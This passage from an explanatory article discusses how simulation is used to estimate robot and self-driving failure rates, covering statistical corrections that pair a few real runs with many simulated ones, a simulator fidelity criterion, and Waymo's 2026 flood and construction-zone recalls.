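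In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, with a benchmark of 2,989 paired recordings from eight robot tasks. They analysed 324,000 short simulated segments, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full attempts at 20 to 30 segments each. They found that a world model's reliability as a tester depended more on how well it followed the robot's actions over a long run than on how realistic its images looked. Their own model improved on strong existing ones by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement.

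A key measure in their framework is the correlation between real and simulated success rates across policies. This is useful for picking the best of several policies, but it ignores any error that affects them all equally. If a simulator halved every policy's failure rate, the correlation would still be perfect. Similarly, Ctrl-World's success rates in the table above have a correlation of about 0.91 with the real ones across the three tasks, even though they are 63 points too low.

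Both comparisons use ordinary tasks in which failures are fairly common, so they are weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 runs. Checking directly whether simulated and real results agree on such rare failures would take tens of thousands of real runs. A tester can instead stage the rare situation, for example by flooding a test track, and check whether the results agree there.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

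Suppose the company has run 2,000 simulated floods, and the robot failed in 5% of them. It then drives the robot through 40 real floods and simulates each one again under the same conditions. The robot fails in four of the real runs (10%) and in two of their simulated twins (5%). The simulator therefore appears to underestimate failures by five percentage points, and the company adds this difference to the result from the 2,000 runs:

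estimate = mean of N simulated runs + mean of (real − simulated) over n pairs

The corrected estimate is 5% + 5%, or 10%. That is the same as the result of the real runs alone, because the 40 twins happened to fail at the same rate as the 2,000 simulated runs. The benefit of the simulated runs is that they can reduce the uncertainty. If the N runs are separate from the pairs, the variance is

σ_S²/N + σ_D²/n

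where σ_S² is the variance of a simulated result and σ_D² is the variance of the difference within a pair. The differences vary little if the simulator fails in the same floods as the real robot. The totals of four and two failures don't show whether it does, so the table gives all three possibilities.

| Simulated failures whose real twin also failed | Correlation | Standard error | Real runs needed for the same precision without simulation |
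|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.69 | 3.5 points | 74 |
| One | 0.31 | 5.0 points | 37 |
| Neither | −0.08 | 6.1 points | 24 |

The 40 real runs alone have a standard error of 4.7 points. Adding the simulator reduces this error only if both of the simulator's failures match real ones. With plenty of simulated runs, the correction helps when the correlation between simulated and real results is above σ_S/(2σ_R), which is 0.36 here. σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of a simulated and a real result.

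More simulation would hardly help. Even in the best case, an unlimited number of simulated runs would leave the standard error at about 3.4 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs. The division of a fixed budget that gives the smallest error is

N/n = (σ_S/σ_D) × √(cost of a pair / cost of a simulated run)

In the best case, σ_S and σ_D are about equal, so if a pair costs 100 times as much as a simulated run, the company should run about ten simulations per pair. With 400 simulated floods instead of 2,000, the standard error would be 3.6 points.

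Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this kind of correction to a robot arm that picks up objects. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. To make the pairs more comparable, they averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions.

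For a policy trained only on picking up a tomato, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This saved over 25% of the trials needed to get an interval that narrow from real tests alone. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%.

The saving disappeared when the researchers left out the hardest of the general policy's four starting positions. The correlation fell to −0.05, and none of their methods did better than real tests alone. The simulator had correctly shown that one position was harder than the others, but not which objects would be difficult in the easier positions. Similarly, a simulator may correctly show that floods are more dangerous than rain without predicting which floods the robot will fail in. A correction within the flood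 stratum needs those predictions to be accurate.

A tester can also use the simulator as a control variate, which means scaling its contribution according to its correlation with the real results, so that a useless simulator has little influence. Badithela and colleagues warn that a small number of pairs gives an unreliable estimate of this scaling. In their tests, the resulting confidence intervals could contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. The intervals from their own method are valid for any number of runs, but are sometimes wider.

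No correction can make up for too few real failures. If all 40 real floods and all their twins had gone well, the average difference between them and its calculated standard error would both be zero. But the real failure rate could still be as high as 7%. The method suits floods, where the robot fails often enough to compare results, but not ordinary trips, where it fails once in a million.

The 40 floods also have to resemble those in real use. A test track may have realistic water but the wrong mix of depths, and the frequencies would then be wrong again.

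Errors in how simulated road users behave are the hardest to correct in this way, because nobody can ask cyclists to swerve in front of a robot 40 times. Feng and colleagues' track tests put a real car among simulated vehicles, so the car's physics were real, but the other drivers still behaved as the simulation prescribed.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

A tester may want to know whether a simulator is accurate enough to use at all. Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator meets it if

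P(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

where the tester chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of exceeding it, α. They illustrate it with near misses on the road, a tolerance of two percentage points and a required probability of 95%.

| Stage | Near misses in real scenarios | Near misses in simulation | Probability of being within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.3%) | 83% |
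| More simulated runs | The same | 102 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | The same | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes the check. The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval describes only the rate in the simulator, and the rate measured on the road, 3.4%, is well outside it. A claim about real driving would also have to allow for the two-point tolerance and the uncertainty in the 500 real scenarios. If real use later contradicts the result, the tester has to repeat the check.

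With so few real scenarios, a good simulator can easily fail the check. If the true rate were 3.4% both on the road and in the simulator, estimates from 500 real and 2,000 simulated scenarios would still differ enough to fail about 60% of the time. A tester who keeps adjusting the simulator until it passes may therefore be fitting it to random variation in one small sample. Using a fresh set of real scenarios for the final check would guard against this.

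The criterion has the opposite weakness for rare failures. The delivery robot's failure rate is 0.0061%, so a tolerance of two percentage points is more than 300 times the rate. A sample of 500 random real trips has a 97% chance of containing no failure, in which case a simulator that never shows a failure would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physical models and how engineers developed it. They plan a Bayesian version that would combine such evidence with test results.

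They also note that two matching failure rates may come from different failures, and that a relative tolerance is often more useful than an absolute one. For a safety decision, it would make sense to set a stricter limit on underestimates of the failure rate than on overestimates, because a simulator that misses real failures can get people killed, while one that produces failures that never happen on the road wastes engineers' time.

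### Waymo's recalls over floods and construction zones

Waymo has more simulation than almost any other developer. It reports tens of billions of simulated miles, and its Waymo World Model can generate flooded streets. Even so, it had to recall its fleet in 2026, first over floods and then over road construction.

The filing on floods, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. Manufacturers submit these reports to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had got stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April.

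The car had recognised the danger but responded wrongly. According to the filing, the defect occurs only on faster roads, so a coverage list with a single entry for "flooded road" could be misleading. A tester could tick that entry after a successful run on a slow residential street. Separate entries for each combination of water depth and speed limit would avoid this but make the list much longer.

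Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Measured against a month of trips, the two San Antonio incidents correspond to roughly one per million. At that rate, a random test would need about three million trips for a 95% chance of including one. The failure rate in floods can't be calculated from the filing, which doesn't give the number of flooded roads that Waymo's cars handled safely.

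On the day of the second incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. In the failure sum, this reduces the share of trips that encounter a flood, but not the failure rate during those trips. The recall letter from the regulator, NHTSA, describes the final remedy as still under development.

The construction recall followed in July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes three days of incidents:

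- On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone.
- On 19 April, five cars in Phoenix did the same.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents until it improved how its cars responded to closures. It attributes the Bay Area incidents to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A test that recreated only the Phoenix closures might have missed this other way that cars can enter a construction zone. Zhao and colleagues list roadworks among the reasons the operating distribution keeps changing, and a test set drawn from last month's roads will miss any closures that have started since.

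Thirteen incidents on three days are less informative than 13 independent ones, as with scenarios built from the same clip. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so one unusual set of cones can cause several failures in an evening.

Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles by 29 June. In late November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two further recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped in response to police hand signals. The summer update evidently did not prevent every entry into a closed lane, although the new incidents may have had a different cause.

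None of this shows that simulation failed, because the two filings don't identify which tests Waymo had run. Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a fast road. It may have simulated one, but the car stopped or the simulated water was less dangerous than real water. Or it may have seen the failure in simulation and judged it too rare to delay the service. Recalls also involve only the defects that testing didn't prevent, so they can't show how many it did prevent.

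Waymo could narrow down the explanation by running the April software in its simulator, with the car approaching a flood like the one in San Antonio. Engineers would have to build the scene with the tools they had at the time, without using recordings of the incident. If the simulated car drove into the water, the simulator could have revealed the defect, and Waymo had either not run such a case or not acted on it. If the car stopped, running more floods in that simulator would not have revealed the defect.
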